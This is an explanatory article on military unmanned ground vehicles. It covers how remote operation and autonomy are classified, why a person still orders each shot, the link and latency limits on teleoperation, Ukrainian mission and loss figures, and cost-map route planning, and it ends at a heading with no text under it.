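# Remote operation, autonomy and orders in military unmanned ground vehicles

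## Remotely operated and autonomous vehicles: how the classes are drawn

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no one aboard. UGVs range from machines small enough to carry by hand to vehicles the size of a tank, and they move on wheels, tracks or legs. Armies use them to haul supplies, evacuate the wounded, clear mines, watch the enemy and, increasingly, fire weapons. There is no universal way to classify them, according to *Uncrewed Ground Systems*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). People sort them by size and weight, how they move, and whether they carry weapons.

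Armies also sort unmanned ground vehicles by who controls them, usually into two classes, remotely operated and autonomous. A person drives a remotely operated vehicle, and operates any weapon on it, from a distance over a radio, satellite or fibre-optic link. An autonomous vehicle moves and searches under the control of its own software, though a person must usually still order each shot.

The division between remotely operated and autonomous vehicles is useful but too coarse. A vehicle might follow a track by itself while a gunner several miles away manually aims and fires its machine gun. The driving is autonomous and the weapon is remotely operated, so either label alone would mislead. UNIDIR avoids this problem by applying "autonomy" only to navigation and object recognition, not to the use of weapons, but its definition then doesn't describe how the weapon is controlled.

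### Four ways to share the driving

Two classes, remotely operated and autonomous, are too few to describe even how a vehicle is driven. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people steer robots over rough ground from a distance, describes four modes, which differ in who steers and who can overrule whom.

In direct teleoperation, the operator controls the vehicle's speed and direction remotely, using video and other data from its sensors. The software passes on the operator's commands unchanged. It may colour a steep bank red on the operator's screen, but nothing on board can stop the operator from driving at the bank.

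In safeguarded teleoperation, the operator drives the vehicle, but onboard software checks each command against sensor data and blocks any that would cause a collision or rollover. The software can stop the vehicle, but it does not infer where the operator was trying to go or plan a better path. Whether the operator can override a block depends on the design. This matters in a military vehicle because the operator may have good reason to drive through an obstacle such as a fence.

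In shared-control teleoperation, the operator and the software both steer. The operator gives a direction, the software turns it into wheel movements, and the resulting path combines both inputs. Either can overrule the other. The software may override a reasonable command, and Feng and colleagues warn that such conflicts reduce the operator's trust and lead the operator to override the software in return. Some designs fix the split of authority in advance, while others shift it as the risk, the uncertainty or the operator's workload changes.

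Under supervised autonomy, the software steers. A person sets the objective and the limits, such as how much risk to accept, and steps in only for exceptions or when the vehicle signals for help. The person can overrule the software, but only after noticing that something is wrong, so Feng and colleagues want the software to justify its choices and make clear when it needs a human.

They treat the four modes as points on a continuum and note that real systems often mix them. Specialists disagree about where on that continuum "autonomous" begins. Feng and colleagues count supervised autonomy as the highest form of teleoperation. Robert Testa, an engineer who led US Army work on remote weapons, placed supervised autonomy between full human control and robots that think for themselves, in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Killer Robots*, an article from about 2014. Under the definitions in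 NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), an operator who gives a vehicle one short goal after another is still teleoperating it. Two armies could therefore correctly classify the same machine differently, one as remotely operated and the other as autonomous.

(NIST also separates teleoperation, in which the operator relies on the vehicle's sensors, from remote control, in which the operator watches the vehicle directly. For military vehicles the first is by far the more important case, and "remote operation" here covers both.)

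### Measuring autonomy, and the case against levels

The ALFUS framework was an attempt to replace loose labels with measurement. The working group behind it, whose members came from government agencies and their contractors, first met in July 2003 at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its first customer was Future Combat Systems, an Army programme with the largest planned collection of robots in the US military at the time.

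The group defined autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to achieve its goals. A human operator or another system assigns those goals. Even at the top of the scale, a "fully autonomous" vehicle accomplishes an assigned mission, within a defined scope and without human intervention, while adapting to conditions.

ALFUS rates a system along three axes:

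- mission complexity, or how hard the assigned job is;
- environmental complexity, or how hard the surroundings make it;
- human independence, or how little the system needs a person while doing it.

An example shows why there are three axes. Suppose one vehicle circles a fenced test track for a day without anyone touching the controls. Another drives through wet woodland at night, looking for a crossing point, and needs help from a person twice an hour. The test-track vehicle scores higher on human independence, but the woodland vehicle's performance is clearly more impressive when the other two axes are included.

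The third axis grades systems by what they need a person to do. A "human-operated" system needs someone to drive it. A "human-assisted" one needs help with the details of a plan during a task, a "human-delegated" one needs a person mainly to assign tasks, and a "human-supervised" one needs little more than monitoring at the level of the whole mission. Unfortunately, NIST also called this axis alone the "level of autonomy". Quoting an ALFUS level as a single figure leaves out the terrain and the job, which the framework was meant to take into account.

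Four years later, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, argued against levels altogether. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and judged them counter-productive, partly because of how levels affected design. The idea came from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, whose early work for NASA described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. The armed services had turned this description into a scale with milestones. Developers then built whatever computer functions would move a vehicle up the scale, and paid too little attention to what the person and the machine could do together. The board blamed this for brittle designs that needed extra staff to fill the gaps.

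The more basic part of the complaint is that no single level describes a vehicle, since it changes levels during a mission and may be at several at once. A UGV might drive itself to the edge of a village, hand control to an operator for the last street, and run its detection software throughout.

The board proposed that, instead of using levels, designers decide for each function whether the human or the computer performs it. This allocation may change between the opening, middle and end of a mission, and may differ between the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander. The board also wanted the trade-offs of each choice made explicit. For instance, software that gives the best answer in situations its designers understood may perform poorly in unexpected ones. On this view, autonomy is a property of a function that someone has delegated to a machine, and a vehicle is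 only a collection of such functions.

I think this counts only partly against ALFUS, which never ranked machines by their computers alone and whose mission and terrain axes are useful for comparing test results. But an ALFUS rating describes a system's performance across a mission. It does not show who decides to fire, which is the first thing a commander needs to know about an armed vehicle.

### The functions, one by one

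*Autonomous Behavior Technologies*, a National Academies chapter on UGV software from about 2002, helps to separate navigating (planning a route) from driving (getting the vehicle along it without hitting anything), which people run together in ordinary speech. In its scheme, a "mission planner" chooses destination B, a "navigator" uses a map to plan the route from A to B, and a "pilot" works out the path from moment to moment.

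Five further functions matter for an armed vehicle: detecting objects of interest, tracking them, choosing one as a target, firing, and responding when the link fails. Three classes cover most ways of dividing the seven functions between person and machine. In the remotely operated class, the person does nearly everything. Under supervised autonomy, the vehicle carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under fire-order-only autonomy, the vehicle moves, searches and tracks by itself, but fires only when a person orders that engagement. Human confirmation is a step where a person must approve an action before the machine may take it. The entries are typical arrangements, and individual vehicles depart from them.

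| Function | Remotely operated | Supervised autonomy | Fire-order-only autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Person | Machine; person watches and can take over | Machine |
| Navigate | Person | Machine, to a destination the person sets; person can change the route | Machine, within an area the person sets |
| Detect | Person, from the video | Machine, with the person watching | Machine |
| Track | Person | Machine; person can correct it | Machine |
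| Choose a target | Person | Machine may suggest; human confirmation needed | Machine may suggest; human confirmation needed |
| Fire | Person works the trigger over the link | Machine may aim; human confirmation needed | Machine may aim; human confirmation needed, as an order to fire |
| Respond to a lost link | Machine, by a preset rule | Machine, by a preset rule; it may continue the task | Machine, by a preset rule; it may keep moving and searching but may not fire |

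The remotely operated column has no entry for confirmation because a person performs the act, so there is no machine proposal to approve. The two autonomous columns have the same entries for choosing a target and very nearly the same for firing. They differ in how much of a person's attention they need. Supervised autonomy requires someone to watch the driving and the search. Fire-order-only autonomy needs a person only once there is something to shoot at, which makes it attractive to an army that wants one operator to run several vehicles.

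In the fire-order-only column, an order to fire is a person's explicit instruction to engage one identified target, and it both approves the target and releases the shot. The person giving it relies on detection and tracking that may have gone unmonitored. Four vehicles worked in roughly this way in a trial at Fort Knox in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reported autonomous movement and detection, with a human approving any engagement. OKdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* added tracking to the autonomous functions.

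The last row differs from the others because the machine has to act there in every class. When the link is lost, even a vehicle that a person was steering does what its designers arranged beforehand, even if that is only to stop. The Defense Science Board listed automatic return to base on loss of communications among the proven functions that the US military was underusing.

The machinery can do more than the line at firing allows. Testa said around 2014 that his engineers could "easily" let the remote weapons of the day aim at and engage targets by themselves. The obstacles were doctrine and the sensors and processors, which gave little or no assurance of what the weapon had engaged. He expected people to keep supervising the aim, the target and the trigger in real time. The line also matters legally, because US policy reserves the term "autonomous weapon system" for one that, once activated,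 can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A vehicle that waits for a person to order each engagement does not fit that description, however well it drives itself.

### Two meanings of "fire-order-only"

The phrase "fire-order-only" can have two meanings, which are easily confused. It can mean that the machine needs a person only for the order to fire, or that the machine can act only on explicit orders, so somebody must specify everything it is to do.

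A vehicle could need permission for every shot and still correctly interpret a loose instruction about where to look. A directly teleoperated vehicle does only what each command specifies, and it needs a person for everything, not only for firing. An army can decide by rule whether a vehicle needs permission to fire, but whether the vehicle can act on anything less than an explicit order depends on its abilities, which can change with the software.

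From here on, fire-order-only autonomy means only that a person is needed to give the order to fire. That machines can act only on explicit orders is a separate claim that needs evidence, and there is already some reason not to assume it. ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming* described an August 2026 event where the US Army's research laboratory showed work on directing air and ground robots in ordinary language and interpreting the operator's intent. A laboratory showcase is weak evidence of what would work under fire, but it shows that the Army is trying to move beyond fully specified commands.

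The claim depends on a distinction between two kinds of order. An explicit order states the action, place, time and limits, and leaves little to interpret. An example is "Drive to the bridge by six o'clock, keep to the track, and halt if anything blocks it."

A mission-type order states the result wanted and its purpose, and leaves the method to the subordinate. An example is "Keep the enemy off the bridge until the battalion has crossed, so that it can reach the town tonight." Armies that practise mission command, the philosophy built on such orders, expect junior leaders to work out the method themselves.

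NIST defines a goal as a result to achieve or maintain, a task as a named activity performed to that end, and a mission as the highest-level task assigned to the system. A robot can therefore "carry out its mission autonomously", in NIST's sense, by following a fully explicit order, even if it does not understand why it was sent.

### What armies field in late 2026

Most of the UGVs that armies use in war are remotely operated. Ukrainian forces logged a record 31,398 UGV missions in October 2026, more than four times the January figure, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were simple supply runs. The count does not separate remotely operated missions from autonomous ones, but The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* (2025) describes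 the vehicles as remotely operated and not autonomous. In that article, a Ukrainian captain, Oleksandr Yabchanka, says that the machines have reduced risk but have not yet reduced the number of personnel, because each needs a crew.

The best-known combat episodes also relied on human operators. Dozens of ground vehicles took part in an assault near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, and Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general, points out that they needed human operators. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) opens with two Russian soldiers surrendering to land robots and drones controlled by a pilot miles from the front. Ukrainian officials also say that one UGV with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, describes that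 vehicle as remote-controlled.

Vehicles are becoming autonomous one function at a time, and driving has advanced furthest. *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (UA.News, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian National Guard unit sent a robot nearly 20 kilometres along a set route with no operator intervention. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser sensor to build a three-dimensional model of it, which made the drive much easier than crossing unknown ground. They wanted the vehicle to keep working when the link failed, and operators to be free to watch for mines and ambushes. The unit presented the drive as a world first. That claim may be partly promotional, but it suggests that such runs were still unusual among tens of thousands of missions a month.

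In the United States, driving software has become a separate item that users can add to a vehicle. DARPA (2025), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says the software from its RACER off-road programme works on any vehicle with suitable sensors, without GPS or a route mapped in advance. The US Army is moving beyond experiments into buying autonomous systems and reorganising around them, according to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). In July 2026 it chose four companies for a programme to develop prototypes that can breach minefields and other obstacles autonomously, and in October its acting secretary ordered it to create a command for autonomous systems. The Army is still running trials, including one at Fort Bragg that used autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment and a counter-drone turret on the same problem. The turret's weapon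 needed human authorisation. In another trial, entirely simulated, 13 soldiers spent two weeks running a formation that included two robotic combat vehicles. The Army's priorities for fielding by fiscal 2028 include autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous fires.

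## Remote operation: the loop between operator and vehicle

A remotely operated vehicle and its operator form a loop. A camera on the vehicle takes pictures, software compresses them, and a link carries them to the operator's screen. The operator decides what to do and sends a command back over the link to the motors that steer and drive the vehicle. The next pictures show the result, and the operator adjusts. Every step takes time, and several lose information.

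### Round the loop

The camera adds little delay, since one running at 30 frames a second takes a new picture every 33 milliseconds. But it loses a lot of information. It flattens the ground, shows only part of the surroundings, and on a small vehicle may sit so low that long grass hides a ditch. In Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, retired US Marine Jorge Rivero describes spending nearly forty minutes driving a bomb-disposal robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan in 2013. The robot had four cameras, but none gave a clear view of what the tracks were about to hit, so every few metres Rivero had to stop, switch between cameras and piece together the shape of the ground. This is only one operator's recollection, but Ukrainian crews have a similar problem. One unit navigates using video from a small drone flying nearby, according to *Mechanical medics transform Ukraine's frontline*,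 an article from the Washington think tank CEPA.

Software then has to compress the video. Uncompressed colour video of 1,280 by 720 pixels at 30 frames a second takes about 660 megabits per second. Rivero says that terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service, often give Ukrainian crews as little as 10 megabits per second, so the software has to compress the video about 66-fold. Encoding adds delay, and at such low rates the picture loses fine detail, such as the texture that distinguishes firm ground from mud.

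The link adds a delay that varies. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), a study of remote driving over roadside and mobile-phone networks, cites earlier findings that a small, steady delay harms remote driving less than a changing one. The receiving computer can therefore store pictures briefly and release them at an even pace, which makes the operator's video smoother but delays it further.

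Video reaches the operator after a delay, so the screen shows where the vehicle was. The operator also can't feel the vehicle tilt or its tracks slip. Feng and colleagues point out that all the operator's knowledge of the terrain comes through the vehicle's sensors. Experienced operators are better at predicting how the vehicle will behave on the terrain, while novices tend to drive more cautiously.

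A steering command contains far less data than video, but it still has to cross the link, and the vehicle then has to carry it out. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), a trial over a mobile network, the combined delay from the network and the steering system reached 750 milliseconds. The steering response depended largely on the vehicle's own controls and mechanics, which a faster link would not improve. After analysing about 250 seconds of driving, the researchers considered the system safe below 20 km/h.

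### What delay does to driving

The distance a vehicle covers before a correction takes effect is its speed multiplied by the total delay. At 20 km/h, a vehicle moves 5.6 metres every second. If the picture takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, and the command takes another 0.1 seconds to reach the vehicle and turn its wheels, the vehicle travels 1.7 metres before the correction takes effect. With a total delay of 0.75 seconds, it travels 4.2 metres. These distances exclude the operator's thinking time, which a driver in the cab would also need, so they are the extra distance added by driving remotely.

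Delay also makes steering unstable, because each correction responds to an error that has since changed. The driver steers too far, sees the result late and steers too far the other way. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) isolated this effect in a simulator, where a software controller tried to keep a vehicle in its lane 30 times at each of six delay settings. The controller behaved identically every time, so only the delay could explain the differences. The vehicle strayed further when the video delay was longer, and delaying the commands as well made the steering less stable and ended more runs early. The harm was not proportional to the delay.

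A person can adapt in ways that a fixed controller can't, by slowing down or learning to steer ahead of the delayed video, but trials with people are laborious. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) used nine drivers, with an average age of 22, who trained under long delays and then performed 11 driving tasks three times each. The researchers discarded any run in which the vehicle rolled over, left the road for five seconds or averaged less than 18 km/h. The speed rule limited how far drivers could slow down, which is the obvious way to cope with delay.

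Slowing down at the front also gives enemy drones more time to find the vehicle. A Ukrainian operator told CEPA about guiding a vehicle with a casualty aboard across 1.7 kilometres of exposed ground. The Starlink connection dropped every five metres, and the trip took two and a half hours, an average of about 0.7 km/h. The vehicle got through, but the operator attributed this to luck and estimated that 95 of 100 such missions would fail.

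### Radio, satellite and fibre

Radio is the simplest link and the most exposed to interference. Its range depends heavily on equipment and terrain. Janes reports a range of 500 metres for one Ukrainian vehicle when jamming blocks satellite navigation. The unit in CEPA's article typically gets about 7 kilometres from a mesh network, in which each radio passes on the others' signals, and up to 30 kilometres when a small aircraft carries a relay. Buildings and uneven ground block radio signals. In Rivero's bomb-disposal team, losing line of sight around buildings and ditches was the most common cause of mission failure. When this happened, the team leader had to approach the bomb on foot. Russian jamming and interference from Ukraine's own equipment both degrade Ukrainian radio control.

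A satellite link almost removes the limit on distance. A representative of the company that makes the 500-metre vehicle told Janes that, with Starlink, its staff could drive it from Kyiv. Robot Today's *Future warfare unmanned ground vehicles from logistics mules to front line robots* goes further, saying that range stopped being a constraint once small Starlink terminals became available in early 2025. Range may no longer be a constraint, but an operator also needs a connection that stays up, and the casualty run shows how badly things can go without one. The terminal needs a clear view of the sky, and a Latvian soldier quoted in Developments Today's *Autonomy still depends on connectivity* said that dense foliage can quickly weaken or block the connection to Latvian-made UGVs.

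Jammers have no effect on a fibre-optic cable trailed behind the vehicle. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that the cable limits how far the vehicle can go and that blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. Video sent by radio may break up and then recover when the vehicle moves, but a cut cable ends the connection for good unless the vehicle carries another link.

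Crews therefore combine links. They keep radios as a backup for Starlink, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, and use airborne relays. The unit in CEPA's article sometimes sends a second robot forward just to carry a relay. In *Killer robots are coming, and the battlefield will never look the same*, the New York Times reporter Varenikova describes a February 2026 attack on a Russian-held school in Kupiansk in which the drivers worked through relays from a city far from the front.

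Russia's combat trial of the Uran-9 in Syria had shown how poorly a control link can perform in a town. The Uran-9 is a tracked combat vehicle with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. A speaker named Anisimov presented the trial's results at a naval academy in St Petersburg in April 2018. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reports that crews could control the vehicle at an average range of only 300 to 500 metres among low-rise buildings. Task & Purpose puts the intended range at 2,800 metres. Crews lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

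Besides problems with the link, a translation of the findings on the blog btvtinfo (2019) lists six delays or failures of the cannon, two failures of the thermal sight and unreliable running gear. The vehicle could fire only when stationary. Anisimov saw short communication range and low autonomy as problems for such vehicles worldwide, according to the American Foreign Policy Council.

### The best-known attacks and defences in Ukraine

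Most accounts of what armed UGVs have achieved in Ukraine come from the units that used them. A brigade spokesman, Volodymyr Dehtiarov, made the attack near Lyptsi public on television on 20 December 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* reported his account as a claim and noted that he had not said when the attack took place. Dehtiarov spoke of dozens of "robotic and unmanned" units, apparently counting explosive flying drones along with the ground vehicles, so there may have been fewer ground vehicles than some retellings suggest. Ryan lists the ground vehicles' jobs as surveillance, mine clearing and machine-gun fire.

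On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine announced that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. Varenikova dates the attack to the summer of 2025, in the Kharkiv region, and describes a video of it. Small remotely controlled vehicles, each carrying 66 pounds of explosives, drove towards a trench. A flying drone dropped a bomb, one vehicle blew itself up and the others held back. A cardboard sign offering surrender then appeared above the trench, and two Russian soldiers walked out. There is therefore good evidence that something like this happened, but experts told The Moscow Times (2026) that the announcement was mainly a public-relations move. Varenikova adds that after such an operation soldiers still have to come forward to hold the ground, or at least to change batteries.

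Reports of the 45-day defence by a gun-armed DevDroid vehicle have much the same source. Press accounts of both episodes rely heavily on Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the summer attack and also commands the company that ran the DevDroid. Kirichenko calls the defence a claim. The details in LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* make it more believable, but they also suggest that the defence was not continuous. The vehicle served at several positions and left the line briefly each time it needed maintenance, which a team carried out more than two miles behind the front. It worked in poor weather, when flying drones could see little, and Zinkevych says the enemy never hit it. Varenikova reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them, so the DevDroid's record, even if accurate, is exceptional.

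Failed attacks are harder to document because neither side publicizes its own. In late October 2026, Ukraine reportedly sent 28 robots with grenade launchers or explosive charges against Russian positions near Lyman. A Russian channel said that drones had repelled the attack, and pro-Russian sources reported that all 28 robots were destroyed. Ukraine's command had confirmed nothing by 6 November, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026). The Ukrainian outlet Channel 24 said in *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026) that the assault had stunned Russian military bloggers.

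### Missions, losses and crews

Assaults are a small part of what ground robots do. Ukraine's defence ministry publishes monthly counts of logistics and evacuation missions. The mission figures below are from Channel 24's reporting for 2026, and the percentages are calculated from them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026), which covers January to August, gives counts that differ by a few missions.

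| Month (2026) | Missions | Rise on the month before |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | – |
| February | 7,960 | 6% |
| March | 9,072 | 14% |
| April | 11,028 | 22% |
| May | 14,059 | 27% |
| June | 16,663 | 19% |
| July | 19,935 | 20% |
| August | 25,136 | 26% |
| September | 28,491 | 13% |
| October | 31,398 | 10% |

The ten-month total is about 171,000 missions. These numbers are better evidence than a unit's press statement because the military verifies each mission in its DELTA software before counting it, as ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) describes. But each verified mission also earns the unit points towards new equipment, which gives units a good reason to report every one. The Kyiv Independent notes that only successful missions are logged, so the counts don't show how often missions fail.

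Some of the growth reflects more units reporting. Their number rose from 117 to 230 in about five months, according to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*. If those figures apply to January and May, the average unit completed about 64 missions in January and 61 in May, which suggests that robots were spreading through the army without each unit using them more.

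Varenikova's article describes the 9,000 missions in March as the work of armed vehicles, but the ministry's series gives the same figure for logistics and evacuation. Ground robots still carry out few medical evacuations, at most 0.3% of the total according to UA.News.

Estimates of losses vary widely. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that the company had lost two vehicles in its last 60 missions, one to a drone and one to operator error. Robot Today, a trade publication, says a typical supply vehicle survives only seven or eight trips. An officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. A commander in Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine's black soil* said many models fail on their first combat mission, and blamed mud, overheating electronics and weak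 components.

As a rough estimate, Ukraine would have lost about 1,000 vehicles in October's 31,398 missions at the 92nd Brigade company's loss rate, and about 4,200 at Robot Today's. Ukraine contracted for more than 22,000 vehicles in roughly the first half of 2026, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026), or about 3,700 a month. On the higher estimate, October's losses would have exceeded the average number of vehicles Ukraine contracted for each month earlier in the year.

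Each side's claims about enemy losses are inconclusive. In TASS's *Battlegroup North eliminates over 60 Ukrainian ground robotic systems near Kharkov*, a Russian drone commander said that one division had destroyed more than 60 Ukrainian ground robots in November 2026. Ukraine's claims about Russian losses are inconsistent. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) gives a figure for that year alone that exceeds the General Staff's count of 3,213 for the whole period since 2022.

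Remote operation also needs more people than the word "unmanned" suggests. In CEPA's article, one soldier drives and another navigates. An executive at the arms maker Frontline Robotics told Business Insider that two operators, 20 to 50 kilometres away, drive the robot that carries the company's grenade-launcher turret, according to News Anyway. The same article describes these robots as "driven autonomously", even though operators drive them. Workshops of ten to twelve people in a brigade's unmanned systems battalion support the operators, according to Rivero. Trained crews are also scarce. The Kyiv Independent reports robot companies or battalions in almost every Ukrainian brigade, but a battalion commander in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* says that most brigades have no working specialised unit.

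All this effort keeps operators farther from danger. Rivero cites the Ukrainian General Staff as reporting that robots have cut casualties by up to 30 percent, but War on the Rocks describes what appears to be the same figure as a 2024 model's estimate of what systematic use could achieve in the units that robots support.

### Why armies want to replace the remote operator, and why they may not

The strongest reason to give a vehicle some autonomy is that its link to the operator can fail. An operator who loses the video feed loses control of the vehicle, or at least has to rely on whatever response its designers programmed. That risk was one motive for a 20-kilometre autonomous drive in Ukraine.

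The number of operators needed is another constraint. If each vehicle needs two people throughout its journey, an army that doubles its vehicles on the road at any one time needs twice as many operators. Faster journeys would help, but a short trip over bad ground can take hours, and driving a ground robot takes far more time than flying a small attack drone. The work is also tiring, because the operator has to steer by a poor picture while watching for mines and drones. In the 5G trial, delayed steering added to the driver's mental load.

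Cost is the first argument for keeping remote operation. Robot Today puts a supply vehicle at about $16,000 to $18,000, and Small Wars Journal puts an armed one at $10,000 to $30,000. Autonomous driving needs a lot of computing. RAND's commentary points out that putting the computers on the vehicle makes it more expensive and complicated, while keeping them elsewhere makes it dependent on a link again. Simple vehicles are also easier to repair in a workshop near the front, but they leave more of the difficult work to the operator. Small Wars Journal warns that driving one is harder to learn than it looks.

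Remote operation also keeps a person's judgement in every part of the mission, including driving, searching and shooting. A Ukrainian company commander with the call sign Grek defends this in News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026), saying that robots can take on the most dangerous work while humans provide "judgment, control, and responsibility". The operator's judgement is limited by what the screen shows, but the operator can still decide that a mission no longer makes sense and turn the vehicle round.

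Cost and losses together may determine how quickly armies change. An army that expects to lose a supply vehicle after eight trips has little reason to fit it with expensive sensors, unless they help it survive many more trips or let one operator run several vehicles.

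## Autonomous driving across country

A movement order can be as short as "Go to this grid reference", which is a point on a map written as coordinates. A human driver can work out the rest, but when no one is steering, software has to do it. The software estimates the vehicle's position, senses the ground, grades how hard each part is to cross, plans a route, steers along it, and plans again when the route turns out to be wrong.

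### From a grid reference to a cost map

The software must first determine where the vehicle is. Armies jam satellite navigation signals, so developers treat them as one input among several, according to Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*. Another input is an inertial sensor, which measures how the vehicle accelerates and turns. The software uses these measurements to calculate how far the vehicle has moved since its last known position, but small errors build up. Cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, help correct them. If a tree is two metres closer than it was in the last scan, the vehicle has probably moved two metres towards it.

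Robots can navigate this way without a satellite signal. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (Hudson, Talbot and colleagues, 2021) describes a team of robots that explored tunnels and caves, each building a map from lidar and inertial data while locating itself on that map. Such a map shows positions relative to the starting point, so a vehicle sent to a grid reference also needs the coordinates of its start. If its position estimate drifts by 1 percent of the distance travelled, it could be 100 metres off after 10 kilometres. The vehicle can correct the drift by matching its surroundings to a stored terrain map, if the army has a good one.

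Vehicles in DARPA's RACER programme carry several lidars, stereo, colour and infrared cameras, and radar, according to Army Technology. At the start of the programme, DARPA (2022) said that the sensors collected four terabytes of data an hour. Ukrainian crews often get a Starlink connection of 10 megabits a second. The sensors collect nearly 900 times as much data as that connection could carry, so the driving software has to run on the vehicle.

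Speed makes sensing harder. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which describes a one-fifth-scale test truck, gives a limit of about 10 metres per second (36 km/h) for the truck's software. Above that speed, the truck moves so far during each scan that the data are distorted and the position estimate becomes less accurate. The sensors also don't reach far enough ahead to give the truck time to react.

The software then grades the ground. For the first RACER tests, DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022) distinguished hazards that could severely damage the vehicle from impediments that could do little harm. The grade depends on the vehicle, since a log that stops a small robot may be trivial for a 12-ton tracked one. The software records the grades in a cost map, a grid in which each square has a number for how difficult or dangerous it is to cross.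 Firm grass gets a low number, soft ground a higher one, and a cliff an infinite one.

### Choosing a route

A planner looks for the route with the lowest total cost. For a military vehicle, the cost can have three parts:

$$C=\sum_{i}\left(w_t\,t_i+w_r\,r_i+w_e\,e_i\right)$$

The sum runs over the segments of the route. For each segment, $t_i$ is the travel time, $r_i$ is the terrain risk (the danger of getting stuck, tipping over or breaking something) and $e_i$ is the exposure to the enemy. The weights $w_t$, $w_r$ and $w_e$ set how much each term counts.

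*UGV-Conditioned Multi-UAV Informative Planning on a Shared Exposure Belief* (2026), a paper on ground vehicles that work with scouting drones, uses a version of the cost that includes only time and exposure. It calculates exposure as the level of danger at each step multiplied by the time the vehicle spends there. Slow ground in view of the enemy therefore raises the cost through both time and exposure. Uncertainty about the threat in a square also raises its cost.

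Even a small map contains too many routes to check one by one, so the planner in that paper uses A\*, a standard search method that extends the most promising partial routes first. It ranks each by the cost so far plus an estimate of the cost remaining. If the estimate is never too high, A\* finds the lowest-cost route on the map, though that route may be a poor one on the ground if the map is wrong.

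Suppose that a vehicle can reach its grid reference over an open ridge or through a wet wood, with these invented values:

| Segment | Time (minutes) | Terrain risk (points) | Exposure (minutes in view) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge: farm track | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ridge: open crest | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| **Ridge, total** | **10** | **2** | **6** |
| Wood: forest track | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Wood: stream crossing | 8 | 4 | 1 |
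| **Wood, total** | **18** | **6** | **1** |

If all three weights are 1, the ridge totals 10 + 2 + 6 = 18 and the wood totals 18 + 6 + 1 = 25, so the vehicle takes the ridge, which has the lower total. Raising only the exposure weight to 3 brings the ridge to 10 + 2 + 18 = 30 and the wood to 18 + 6 + 3 = 27, so the vehicle takes the wood. The choice changes at an exposure weight of 2.4, where a minute in view counts as much as 2.4 minutes of driving. If the weight on terrain risk is then doubled as well, the ridge totals 32 and the wood 33, and the vehicle takes the ridge again.

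The ground and the enemy are the same in all three cases, so the choice of route depends on the weights, which a person sets. *Radiation Search Operations using Scene Understanding with Autonomous UAV and UGV* (2016), which planned routes for a ground robot with A\*, leaves the weights to the system's designer. In a simulation reported in *Multi-Objective Cooperative Search of Spatially Diverse Routes in Uncertain Environments* (2017), a planner produced three different routes between the same two points when the researchers changed the weights on distance, ease of terrain and variation in the ground.

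Other methods still require judgement, but in a different form. *APULSE* (2025) seeks to reduce risk within a limit on travel time, which someone has to set. In the example, a limit of 15 minutes forces the vehicle over the ridge however dangerous the crest is. The planner also needs some assumption about where the enemy is. *CoverNav* (2023) recommends choosing cover as if an observer might see the vehicle at any moment. This is sensible when the enemy's position is unknown, but may lead to long detours when it is known.

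A simple movement order therefore depends on a judgement about how much danger the vehicle should accept to save time. The person giving the order may not have made that judgement. If an engineer set the weights months earlier and nobody has changed them, the vehicle will take the same risks to deliver blood to a surgeon as to return empty water cans.

### Steering and replanning

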